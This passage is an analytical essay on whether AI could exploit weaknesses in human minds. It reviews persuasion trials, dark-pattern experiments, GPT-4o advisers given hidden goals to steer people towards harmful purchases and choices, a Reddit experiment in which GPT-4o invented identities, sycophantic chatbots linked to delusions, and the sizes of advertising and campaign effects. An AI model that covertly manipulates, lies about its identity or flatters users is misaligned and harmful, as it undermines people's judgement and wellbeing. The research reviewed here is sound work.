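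Linch thinks AI is still somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in a broader sense, which includes building relationships and founding movements. He thinks this mainly because AI has had much less visible influence on the world than persuaders better than professionals should have had. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Participants in these trials were paid to talk, which removes that difficulty.

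The other reading is that persuasion is approaching a ceiling, but the study that found one shows it only for single messages. Bocconi University describes this study, from March 2025, in which nearly 26,000 Americans read single messages by 24 models. The messages moved opinions by 5.8 points on average, about as far as messages by humans did. Larger models did better only because they were more likely to write something coherent and on topic. Models could move opinions further in conversation.

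Claim density may also have a limit. If each doubling of the number of claims moves people 2.6 points, moving them another 10 points would require more than 500 claims in the same 14 minutes, or about one every second and a half, which is faster than anyone can read. To become much more persuasive within a single conversation, AI will probably need better claims or a different method.

The trials provide little evidence about whether a different method exists. The models in the 2026 opinion experiments were instructed to provide information, so unsurprisingly, information explains most of their success. They were not searching for unknown weaknesses, and their failure to reveal one should lower the odds only slightly. Linch gives a reason to think that such experiments understate what models can do. In OpenAI's own tests, contractors placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile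 of those by users of a Reddit forum devoted to changing people's minds. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o on the forum, where it invented personal histories such as being a trauma counsellor, it reached the 98th percentile. Lying about one's identity is not a new method either, but the comparison suggests that a model with fewer restrictions may be more persuasive.

A freer search would need records of which conversations worked, and the argument from scarce feedback depends on an adversary not having them. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported both trials, now has many thousands of such records. It has released only 24 example transcripts from the 2026 trial, partly because the full set could be used to train models to persuade.

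## Randomised trials of covert manipulation

The chatbots in those trials argued openly, even when they hid which side they were working for, so the trials may be the wrong place to look for exploits. Covert manipulation changes someone's attitudes or actions by means that work only while the person does not recognise them, and a written policy debate offers little opportunity for it. Other researchers have tested hidden influence more directly, using misleading web pages, dishonest advisers and computer networks full of decoys.

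### Misleading web pages

A dark pattern is a page design that tricks or pressures people into a choice they would not otherwise make. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) told people at the end of an online survey that they would receive a data-protection plan, free at first and then for a monthly fee. Participants did not know that the plan was fictitious.

Members of the control group could simply accept or decline, and 11 per cent accepted. In the mild version, one button recommended accepting and the other mentioned only "other options". Anyone who chose the second had to click on a statement saying they did not want to protect their data. This raised acceptance to 26 per cent. The aggressive version also made people wait through several pages about identity theft before they could refuse, then asked a confusing final question. Acceptance rose to 42 per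 cent, so the design changed the decision of about a third of the people who would otherwise have refused. A much higher monthly fee made no noticeable difference to acceptance.

Some of this influence was overt. A person who gives in after the third page of warnings knows what the site is doing, and may reasonably decide to accept now and cancel later. A second experiment tested tactics separately. Two of the most effective were putting the cost in small print and asking a trick question. Each roughly doubled acceptance, and both work only on people who misread the page.

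The aggressive version made people angry, and some abandoned the survey, so the 42 per cent is probably a little too high. The mild version caused hardly any resentment, which makes it more useful to a company that wants to keep its customers. The mild version worked best on people with less education, but some later studies found no link between education and the ability to spot dark patterns, so it is unclear who is most at risk.

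Experiments in other settings have found the same general result. In *Dark patterns in online shopping*, Sin, Harris and colleagues found that every dark pattern they tested made people more impulsive about a hypothetical purchase. In a field experiment, a browser extension changed the cookie notices people saw during ordinary browsing, and dark patterns made them consent more often.

Higher acceptance doesn't prove that people chose against their own wishes. One large online experiment therefore checked whether people's choices about their data contradicted preferences they had stated. Such contradictions were 6 to 12 percentage points more common with dark patterns than with a placebo design. This comes closer to measuring a weakness as defined here. The effect is much smaller than the 31-point difference between the aggressive and plain versions, though the tasks also differed.

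### People who are trying to refuse

Most people have no firm view on data-protection plans, so these experiments provide little evidence about the strong claim. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, came closer to testing it by asking people to choose the most private settings on a mock video-streaming site. Several dark patterns still got participants to give up information, even though the participants understood the goal. Nagging, or asking repeatedly, also worked on its own. But a substantial minority got past dark patterns to stop a site from selling their data.

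A confusing page can make a person act against his intention without weakening it. Someone who ticks the wrong box still wants privacy and believes he has it, just as a guard who has decided to keep a door shut might open it because he thinks it is a different door. The strong claim is easier to satisfy if it includes such mistakes, but the adversary must then control what the person sees and rely on nobody checking. An experimenter had also given these participants their goal only minutes earlier, and they lost nothing by failing, so it was hardly a considered resolve.

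### An adviser with a hidden goal

An adviser, unlike a web page, can respond to each person's doubts. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to an honest adviser or one of two manipulative ones, all running on GPT-4o. Each participant discussed either three purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or three personal problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend.

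Every case had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that did not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but a subscription that eventually exceeded the budget. The harmful ways of handling a personal problem were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. The manipulative advisers were told they would earn 100 points for steering the participant to one particular harmful option, 50 for another and nothing for the good one. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

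With the first manipulative adviser, people shifted towards a harmful option in 61 per cent of the financial cases, compared with 28 per cent with the honest adviser. (The paper's abstract gives 62 and 36 per cent, but the effect size it reports matches 61 and 28.) For personal problems, the shares were 42 and 13 per cent.

These gaps of about 30 points overstate what manipulation added, because the honest adviser also changed people's choices, in the opposite direction. It moved people to the best purchase in 32 per cent of cases, while the manipulative adviser did so in 5 per cent. Nobody made the decisions without an adviser, but if 40 per cent of people would have moved to a harmful purchase on their own (an invented figure), honest advice would have lowered that share by 12 points and manipulation would have raised it by only 21.

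It is also unclear how much the secrecy mattered, because the researchers did not test a third kind of adviser, one that had the same goal but disclosed it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made roughly that comparison for political opinions and found that disclosing the chatbot's instructions halved the shift in opinion.

Participants played customers with invented needs, chose between unbranded products, and had no money at stake. In that position, relying on an adviser that seems competent is often sensible. However, the task included the needs, the budget and the product descriptions, so participants could have found some of the evidence against the harmful options themselves. A person who picked a product that exceeded the budget because an adviser praised it would probably not endorse that choice on reflection.

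### What a list of tactics added

The second manipulative adviser had the same goal as the first, but also had a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. Harmful shifts occurred in 60 per cent of its financial cases and 42 per cent of its emotional ones, almost the same as for the first adviser.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, but their simpler adviser also had the participant's scores on a personality questionnaire and instructions to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. GPT-4o's training data presumably also included most of the listed tactics, so the list may have repeated what the model had already learned.

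The trial was also too small to rule out a useful gain. With about 38 people per group and three decisions per person, it could have missed an improvement of around 10 points. The ratings were more sensitive, but the list's effect on them was mixed. In financial cases, the shift towards the adviser's chosen option was larger with the list (d = 0.68) than without it (d = 0.48). In emotional cases, the shift was smaller with the list (d = 0.34, compared with 0.56).

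The list may have made people more likely to notice the manipulation. Among those who discussed purchases, 29 per cent of people with the second adviser (eleven people) mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13 per cent with the first (five people) and none with the honest one. With numbers this small, the difference between the two manipulative advisers could be due to chance. Most people still found both manipulative advisers helpful.

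The researchers also sorted the second adviser's replies by tactic. It mostly used pleasant tactics, such as charm and making people feel good, and used guilt much less. Only 1.4 per cent of its financial replies and 2.9 per cent of its emotional ones matched none of the tactics on their list. Any unknown tactic should have been among these replies, but they mainly offered reassurance and agreed with what the user already thought.

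### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

An adversary may not need to choose the advice if he can make bad advice look good. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave more than 200 people right and wrong answers from an AI, each with an explanation. The explanations for the wrong answers were written to be convincing. People reported almost the same trust in these wrong answers as in correct answers with ordinary explanations.

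Equal trust does not prove that the explanations were responsible, because someone who can't tell whether a medical answer is right might trust a wrong one just as much with a dull explanation. The comparison between styles is better evidence that the explanations mattered. Explanations that cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone, with reasoning suited to the field, preserved the most trust, and styles that did not fit the subject sharply reduced it. People were more vulnerable when questions were harder, and more vulnerable in medicine and business than in mathematics and law. Younger people, people with less education and those who already trusted AI were also more vulnerable.

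Imitating an expert is one of the oldest tricks con artists use. The result resembles the finding from the persuasion trials that false claims persuade about as well as true ones. The technique also gives the adversary little control over what people believe, since he can only make them more likely to accept whatever wrong answer the system produces.

Trust depended mainly on the explanation in front of the person and carried over little from one question to the next, but people who repeatedly caught the AI misleading them gradually trusted it less. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) had simulated the effects of this loss of trust. Each visible error made the simulated user less willing to rely on the AI, so a few attacks at moments of high trust could do more damage than frequent ones. The lying trivia assistant trained by Musaffar and colleagues used a similar principle with real people.

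### Turning a list of biases into traps

Psychologists' lists of biases would be more worrying if someone could pick a bias and build a working exploit from it. Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to do this as a defence against hackers in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*. With funding from IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, they built traps into a simulated company network of 38 machines. Sixty-one people who had passed a hacking skills test spent two days trying to steal data from the network.

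Each trap targeted a known bias. One machine had many accounts whose names and group membership suggested administrator powers, but hidden settings had removed those powers. This was meant to exploit base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when a vivid cue points the other way. Another trap, a note containing login details, offered a quick but risky way forward alongside a slower, more reliable one. It targeted loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

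The traps seemed to work in combination. In the second round of the experiment, hackers in the network with traps aimed 50 per cent of their commands at machines on the route to the valuable data, compared with 68 per cent for hackers in a network without traps. They also set off more security alerts on one important machine. Hackers in the network without traps got further, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0495), and most participants in every group barely got past the first machines.

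However, this may not have been a randomised trial. The groups took part in different months, and Beltz and colleagues do not say that they assigned people to groups at random. Some traps also had no detectable effect on the behaviour they were supposed to change. For example, the fake administrator accounts did not lead to more activity on such accounts or to faster attempts to gain higher privileges.

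The comparison also can't show that the traps worked through biases. The clean network had no decoys, and a hacker with no biases would still spend time on a promising password or an account that looks powerful. Beltz and colleagues acknowledge that targeting accounts with "admin" in the name can be rational. A fairer test would have filled the clean network with equally plausible decoys that did not exploit any particular bias.

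The theory behind the traps could also be used to predict opposite behaviours. The designers of the loss aversion trap assumed that hackers would take a risky shortcut to avoid losing time, but the software that estimated each hacker's biases treated loss aversion as a preference for safer actions. If the same bias can predict both, knowing its name does little to help an adversary decide what to build. The designers still had to guess what would tempt a hacker, much as they would have without a list of biases. This is one reason why a long list of biases may be less dangerous than it looks.

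### Comparing the effects

The main results look similar when they are side by side, but they measure different things against different comparisons.

| Trial | What it counted | Comparison group | With manipulation | What the comparison group had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luguri and Strahilevitz, mild | People who accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | A plain choice |
| Luguri and Strahilevitz, aggressive | People who accepted the plan | 11% | 42% | A plain choice |
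| Sabour and colleagues, purchases | Shifts to a harmful option | 28% | 61% | An honest adviser |
| Sabour and colleagues, personal problems | Shifts to a harmful option | 13% | 42% | An honest adviser |
| Beltz and colleagues | Commands aimed away from the valuable data | 32% | 50% | A network without decoys |

Only the first trial compared manipulation with a neutral presentation of a choice that people believed was real, so its figures are the easiest to interpret. They are far larger than the American nudge units' average of 1.4 points, partly because the nudge units could not hide the costs or obstruct people who wanted to say no.

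None of these figures is directly comparable with the result of the persuasion trials, where AI systems moved people 14 points further on an attitude scale than a neutral conversation did. Someone can move 14 points without changing sides, while a slight change in willingness could turn a refusal into an acceptance in the dark-pattern experiment. The manipulation trials therefore don't show that hidden influence moves people further than open argument does. They do show that simple, familiar tricks can shift people's choices by tens of percentage points when people are paying little attention and have little at stake, so the known weaknesses may be more useful to an adversary than the average effects of nudges suggest.

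### Could these trials have found anything new?

Most of these trials had little chance of finding a weakness that no one had anticipated. Luguri and Strahilevitz took their tactics from existing websites, and Beltz and colleagues started from five named biases. In 2026, Fan and colleagues tested explanations built from seven kinds of reasoning, three kinds of evidence, three tones and two formats. These allow 126 possible combinations, but every element came from earlier work. An experiment of this kind can show that a known tactic is stronger than anyone thought, or that two tactics combine well, but it can't find a tactic that the researchers didn't include.

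The main exception is the adviser that had a goal but no list of tactics, because it was free to try anything. But it wasn't trained on which conversations had succeeded, so it could only draw on what GPT-4o had already learned. A better search would train an adviser on the results of its own conversations, let it use any method, and compare it with one restricted to the most effective known tactics. If the unrestricted adviser did clearly better, researchers could study its transcripts to find out why. The experiment would also produce a skilled manipulator, which is a good reason to be careful about running it at all.

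Few computer security researchers have looked for exploitable weaknesses in the human mind. For their 2025 paper, Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks against AI and found only nine that dealt in any depth with the people using the systems. Psychologists and marketers have studied manipulation for much longer, so the small number is better evidence about computer security than about research on manipulation as a whole.

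As an ethical safeguard, Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported physical or mental health conditions, who may be among the easiest to manipulate. Only about 154 people talked to a manipulative adviser, too few to reveal a tactic that works on one person in 200.

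## Advertising, campaigns and online platforms

Advertisers, political campaigns and online platforms have tried out tactics on millions of people, with a great deal of money at stake. A search that large ought to reveal even a tactic that works on only a few of them. Sceptics argue that if the mind had powerful undiscovered exploits, these organisations would have found some by now, but that the effects they achieve are small. This argument holds only if the effects really are small and the searches could have found larger ones.

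### Election campaigns

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements from American campaigns. In the last two months before a general election, contact raised support for the campaign's candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). The best guess is that a campaign persuades about one in every 800 voters it contacts.

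They also ran nine studies with a national canvassing organisation and found that its visits close to the general election had no effect on average. The canvassers were capable of persuading voters, since in a 2015 mayoral primary in Philadelphia, where all the candidates belonged to the same party, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. Across other experiments, campaign contact moved votes on ballot measures by about 3 points.

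Kalla and Broockman think party labels explain the difference. By the end of a general election, voters have heard the arguments they care about, and most can follow their party. Contact many months earlier often changed people's preferences, but the change faded before election day.

Settled party loyalty resembles a firm resolve more than a passing opinion on policy does, so these failures are some evidence against the strong claim. They are weaker evidence against undiscovered exploits in general, because the campaigners used ordinary arguments and weren't looking for anything stranger.

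One search partly succeeded. The canvassing organisation used early experiments in Ohio and North Carolina to find which kinds of voter responded to its visits, then concentrated on them. In Ohio, this seems to have raised support for its presidential candidate by almost 3 points among the people it visited, after earlier visits to a broader group had no effect. However, that estimate comes from a comparison without random assignment, and Kalla and Broockman warn that it may be a fluke.

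### Political advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

Much of the worry about manipulation concerns online advertisements, which campaigns can aim at particular people. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed all political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. The experiment included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

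Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on people's knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinion of the candidates. The results rule out a change of more than 0.024 standard deviations in how favourably people viewed Donald Trump. For another group of Facebook users, the only advertisements removed were those that campaigns had targeted using their own data about people. This had no effect that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

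But most of these advertisements were not meant to persuade. Among the presidential ones on Facebook, 46 per cent asked for donations and 26 per cent tried to persuade. Most went to the party's supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had already made up their minds. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about what campaigns could have done than about what they did.

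The campaigns may still have spent their money well. The results are compatible with a gain of up to 30 net votes per $1,000 spent, compared with an earlier estimate of about six for television. Online advertisements are so cheap that they can be worth buying even if they persuade very few people.

### How little advertisers know about their own results

Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, concluded from 25 online experiments with large American retailers and financial firms that most advertisers don't know whether their advertisements pay, and that many can't find out. The fact that companies keep buying advertisements therefore doesn't show that they know the advertisements work.

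In a typical retail campaign, the advertisements cost 14 cents per person. To earn a return of 25 per cent, they had to raise average sales by 35 cents per person over about two weeks. Average sales were $7, but the standard deviation was $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. An experiment with 200,000 people would miss a 35-cent effect about three times in four. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical experiment could not distinguish a large loss from a large profit.

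This undermines the idea that advertisers have spent decades searching for weaknesses in the mind, because a search needs feedback and most advertisers had very little. Lewis and Rao found that similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising, as one would expect if nobody could tell which amount was right. If an unknown weakness had made one advertisement work slightly better than the rest, the company would probably not have noticed.

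A powerful exploit would have been much easier to notice. An advertisement that doubled sales, for example, would add $7 per person instead of 35 cents. The sample needed to detect an effect shrinks with the square of the effect's size, so an experiment with about 1,800 people in each group would detect the $7 effect four times out of five, while the 35-cent effect would need about 720,000 in each group for the same chance. Noise in sales figures is therefore a poor explanation for why nobody has reported a large effect, though it can hide a small one.

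### Matching advertisements to personality

Advertisers might persuade more people by tailoring their message to each type of person. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) recounts how, in 2016, Alexander Nix, who ran the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, promoted its supposed success at swaying voters through their individual psychological vulnerabilities. The UK's data protection regulator later found that the company had mostly used standard methods, and that some of its staff had worried that its claims didn't match its work.

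Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran the best-known field test, reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017). They inferred people's personalities from their Facebook likes, then showed them advertisements that either matched their personality or did not. In one campaign, a beauty retailer's advertisements for extraverts showed a woman dancing in a crowd, and those for introverts were quieter. People who saw a matching advertisement were about one and a half times as likely to buy something as those who saw a mismatched one.

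That is a large relative effect on a very rare event. The campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. If equal numbers saw matching and mismatched advertisements, about 15 people in every 100,000 bought something after a matching one and 10 after a mismatched one.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that the comparison was not properly randomised. An advertiser tells Facebook which group to target, but Facebook's software selects who in that group sees the advertisement, favouring people who seem likely to respond. The people who saw the matching advertisements may therefore have been more likely to buy anyway. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results, but the data can't fully settle the question.

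Targeting also helps only if different kinds of people respond differently to the same message, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that some researchers dispute that they do. According to *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, campaign staff believe in targeting more firmly than the mixed research results justify. The large British trial of chatbots found that personalisation added less than half a point on average. Good salesmen already fit their pitch to the customer, so even solid evidence that targeting works would not show that Matz and colleagues had found a new weakness.

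### Changing what people see

Besides showing people advertisements, the owner of a platform decides which of their friends' posts they see. In an experiment that Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014, Facebook secretly hid some of the positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own, a drop of about one word in every thousand. The effect was probably real and went in the direction Facebook had chosen, but even the largest effect in the experiment was tiny (d = 0.02), and word choice is only a rough guide to mood.

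Around the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tried stronger changes. Guess and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 users of each platform, giving some a chronological feed while the rest kept the usual algorithmic one. After three months, the two groups' political attitudes did not measurably differ. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some Facebook users, with the same result. Critics have pointed out that Meta had temporarily adjusted its algorithm to limit misinformation around the election, so the usual feed may have more influence than these experiments suggest.

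Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, paid 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to take a break from the platform. About a quarter received $150 to stay off for six weeks before the election, and the rest received $25 to stay off for one week. The longer break had almost no effect on polarisation, turnout or belief that the election was legitimate. People who left Facebook knew less about recent news. They may also have been slightly less likely to vote for Trump, equivalent to 1.3 per cent of his voters switching to Joe Biden, but the effect fell just short of the researchers' threshold for significance.

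These experiments changed individuals' feeds while everyone around them carried on as usual. If Facebook influences what newspapers cover or what friends talk about, people who leave it are still exposed to that influence, so the experiments would miss it.

A more recent experiment did change attitudes. During the 2024 US campaign, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X. After ten days, people's feelings towards the opposing party had shifted by about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was modest, but the researchers produced it without adding any content and could choose its direction. Most people would expect reading hostile posts to make people more hostile.

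### What a failed search proves

Suppose a company tests n messages, each with the same probability p of being a powerful exploit, and finds none. The chance of finding none is

(1 − p)^n,

which is roughly e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, a run of failures this long would be less than 5 per cent likely if p were above 3/n. The company can therefore be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 failures the limit is 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent, so at most about one such message in 3,300 is a powerful exploit.

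Even within that limit, a program that wrote a million messages of the same kind might produce as many as 300 exploits. The tests may also not be independent. If the 10,000 messages are variations on 50 ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, then n is really 50 and the limit rises to 6 per cent. If a test has a one in ten chance of detecting an exploit that works, the limit is ten times what the simple rule gives.

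A bigger problem is that the rule covers only inputs produced in the same way as the ones tested. Elsayed and colleagues found an effect by computing alterations to photographs. Almost certainly none of the billions of photographs people have taken contained such a pattern by accident, so testing ordinary photographs for another century would not have revealed the effect.

The record of advertising is strong evidence that no slogan or short film can make most people act against a firm resolve. Advertisers rarely test their work on people determined to refuse, but anything that could overcome such determination should work at least as well on people without it, and its effect would have appeared in sales figures. This record is very weak evidence about long conversations, and about inputs that no copywriter would think of producing.

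### Time, clicks and purchases

Believers in undiscovered exploits reply that platforms have looked for ways to hold people's attention rather than change their convictions, and have succeeded. There is good evidence for this. People with chronological feeds spent noticeably less time on Facebook and Instagram, but their politics stayed the same. In the weeks after the payments to stay away ended, people who had taken the long break still spent 23 per cent less time on Facebook and 15 per cent less on Instagram than the comparison group. Habit evidently accounts for some of the time people normally spend there.

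Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. If so, people would not, on reflection, endorse that part of their use, and the platforms are exploiting a weakness on a very large scale. But habit and poor self-control have long been known as weaknesses.

Platforms have tried to influence other things too, since they sell advertising and many advertisers pay for results. But software that is rewarded for purchases can succeed without persuading anyone, by showing the advertisement to people who were about to buy anyway. In an example from Lewis and Rao, an advertisement needs to win over only one person in 6,000 to break even. If the people who see it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who don't, that difference is 600 times the effect needed. A system that can't distinguish this difference from the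 advertisement's effect will mostly learn to find people who were already likely to buy.

### Secret successes

Companies may also have found exploits and kept quiet about them, but there is little evidence for this beyond a motive. The 2014 experiment caused a public outcry over an effect of one word in a thousand, so companies would have reason to hide a larger one. When Kalla and Broockman asked other researchers about unpublished campaign experiments, they heard of at least five, none of which had found an effect. Those researchers didn't work inside a technology company, so this is only slight evidence about what such companies have found.

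A company that could reliably make people buy things would have a strong incentive to use the method, and its advertisers would notice the results. Some proponents answer that platforms deliberately keep their advertisements mediocre because uncannily accurate ones frighten users away. Such secrecy could explain a few bad advertisements, but not all of them.

### Large effects on a few people

The remaining reply is that a small average effect can hide a large effect on a minority, which is arithmetically possible. If an advertisement made one person in 200 spend an extra $100, average sales would rise by 50 cents, and a retailer with the sales figures above would need about 350,000 people in each group to detect the rise reliably. If campaign contact won over one voter in 200 and had no effect on the others, the average effect would be 0.5 percentage points, which is within the confidence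 interval for general elections.

It is harder to establish whether such minorities exist. The Ohio canvassers may have found one, and reports of serious harm to individual users suggest that some people react very differently from the average. However, Allcott and colleagues compared the effects of political advertisements on Democrats and Republicans, on decided and undecided voters, and on people from different ethnic groups, and found no significant differences. Those comparisons could reveal a susceptible minority only if it was concentrated in one of the groups. People who share a trait that nobody recorded would be scattered across all the groups, and the averages would hide their reactions.

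## Case reports of strong effects on a few people

An experiment can easily miss an input that seriously affects one person in 4,000. By the rule of three, a researcher would need about 12,000 participants to be 95 per cent sure of including at least one susceptible person. Doctors and journalists often notice such reactions first, because the people affected come to them.

One case is enough to show that a reaction is possible, if the input caused it. Doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient stop the drug to see whether the symptoms fade, and occasionally give it again to see whether they return. Researchers can run a similar test with flashing lights, varying the flashes while they record a person's brain activity. It would be unethical to try to induce delusions this way, so case reports about chatbots are much harder to interpret.

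### Seizures triggered by flashing pictures

About one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing lights or bold patterns can trigger a seizure. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) explains that an image can do this only if it excites enough neurons in the visual cortex and those neurons fire rhythmically and in step. A larger flashing area excites more of the cortex, and regular flashing sets the rhythm. In susceptible people, the mechanisms that normally stop this synchronized firing from spreading may be impaired.

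Much about the process is still unknown, but some evidence suggests that both conditions are necessary. According to *Visually sensitive seizures* (Fisher, Acharya and colleagues, 2022), drifting stripes can cause discomfort and a large brain response without causing seizures, presumably because they fail to synchronise the neurons. The flicker and patterns that cause seizures are rare in nature, so this weakness too involves a new kind of input.

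In December 1997, an episode of the Japanese cartoon *Pokémon* showed large red and blue fields alternating 12 times a second for several seconds. Hospitals saw 685 children, and more people sought help after news programmes replayed the clip. An official report concluded that over 10 per cent of viewers had symptoms, including headache and dizziness.

It is unclear how many of them had seizures. Snopes' *Pokeman Seizures* rejects the claim that 600 children had epileptic attacks and puts the number at a handful, while HealthDay's *Epilepsy Predisposed Kids to Pokémon Seizures* puts it at more than 100 children and adults. Some sceptics have argued that anxiety spread by news coverage produced many of the milder symptoms. But there were enough seizures for doctors to study as a group. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* reports that 76 per cent of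 the cases were first seizures, so most of these viewers had no reason to think they were at risk.

The broadcast probably revealed a susceptibility that these people already had. In the follow-up study that HealthDay describes, many of those who had further seizures had already been diagnosed with epilepsy. Others developed it later, and the researchers thought those people would probably have developed it anyway.

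Doctors had known for over a century that light could provoke seizures. William Gowers described seizures provoked by bright light in 1881, and a British noodle advertisement caused several in 1993, which led to the first British guidelines on flashing images. But nobody foresaw that a children's cartoon would send hundreds of viewers to hospital. The cartoon's red and blue fields differed relatively little in brightness, and regulators added red flashes to their guidelines only after the broadcast.

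Current broadcasting standards restrict flashes that occur more than three times a second and cover more than about a quarter of the screen. In a model that Jordan and Vanderheiden cite, only 0.1 per cent of the people who would respond to the strongest possible flicker on a large television remain at risk if programmes follow the 2001 British rules. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* (2025) reports that seizures attributed to television became less common in Japan after such rules came in. The rules reduce the risk by limiting what is broadcast, so viewers don't have to do anything.

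The rules don't stop people who want to cause harm. In 2008, attackers posted flashing animations on the forums of the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity. In 2016, someone sent a flashing image to a journalist known to have epilepsy, who had a seizure. Looking away isn't a reliable defence. Jordan and Vanderheiden point out that people take at least 160 milliseconds to react, and a screen running at 60 frames a second can show nine frames in that time.

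For a susceptible person the effect is severe, and willpower can't prevent it. However, an attacker can use the flashes only to cause a seizure, not to make someone sign a contract or open a door, and an attack on a random stranger would nearly always fail. The case therefore doesn't support the strong claim, but it gives some support to the weak claim because it shows that people can be dangerously susceptible for years without knowing it.

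### Delusions and dependence linked to chatbots

In 2025, psychiatrists and journalists began describing people who had developed false beliefs, or become more attached to old ones, during long conversations with chatbots. Pierre and colleagues (2025) reported on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. Its replies encouraged the idea and said she was not crazy. She had also slept very little and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

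She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication. Three months later she relapsed, after stopping the medication, losing sleep again and continuing to use chatbots. Several possible causes were present together, so the relapse can't show which was responsible, although it looks a little like the result of giving a suspect drug a second time.

The *New York Times* described a Canadian man with no history of mental illness who spent about 300 hours over three weeks discussing a mathematical idea with ChatGPT and became convinced that it was a major discovery. He sensibly tried to check this belief, but mostly by asking ChatGPT, which was the source of it. He asked more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He began to doubt the discovery after consulting another company's chatbot.

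Morrin and colleagues (2025) collected more than a dozen cases of delusions linked to chatbots from press reports. Collections like theirs can reveal common features, such as a gradual escalation from practical questions to grand ideas, but not how often chatbots cause delusions, because they leave out everyone who had similar conversations and stayed well.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Many of these accounts involve chatbots that agreed too readily with users. The most notorious example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Users posted replies in which the model praised absurd business plans and congratulated someone who claimed to have stopped taking psychiatric medication.

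OpenAI later said that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the model anyway, because its other tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests before release specifically measured flattery, and users' approval had probably helped to cause the fault.

That update can't explain all the cases, because the Canadian man's conversations took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. But flattery itself does affect people's judgement. In preregistered experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better. The participants were ordinary volunteers and the changes were modest, so the experiments don't show that flattery causes psychosis.

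### Cause, coincidence and earlier illness

Some people would become psychotic while using a chatbot even if chatbots were harmless. Jongsma and colleagues (2019) pooled studies from many countries and estimated about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If that rate applied to them, more than 200,000 would develop a psychotic disorder each year for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Many would presumably talk to it as they fell ill, and some would have delusions about it, as earlier patients did about radio and television.

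That month, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that 0.15 per cent, or about 1.2 million, sent messages that suggested heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same share showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures include everyone who showed the signs, whatever the cause. Roughly 0.4 per cent of people have a psychotic disorder in a given year, so 0.07 per cent doesn't suggest that ChatGPT users are unusually likely to be ill. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are hard to measure because they are so rare.

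Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the clinical notes of about 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region and found 38 whose use of chatbots might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The true number could be higher, because the search could find only cases where a clinician had written about chatbots. But all of these people were already psychiatric patients, and no one can tell from the notes what would have happened without the chatbot.

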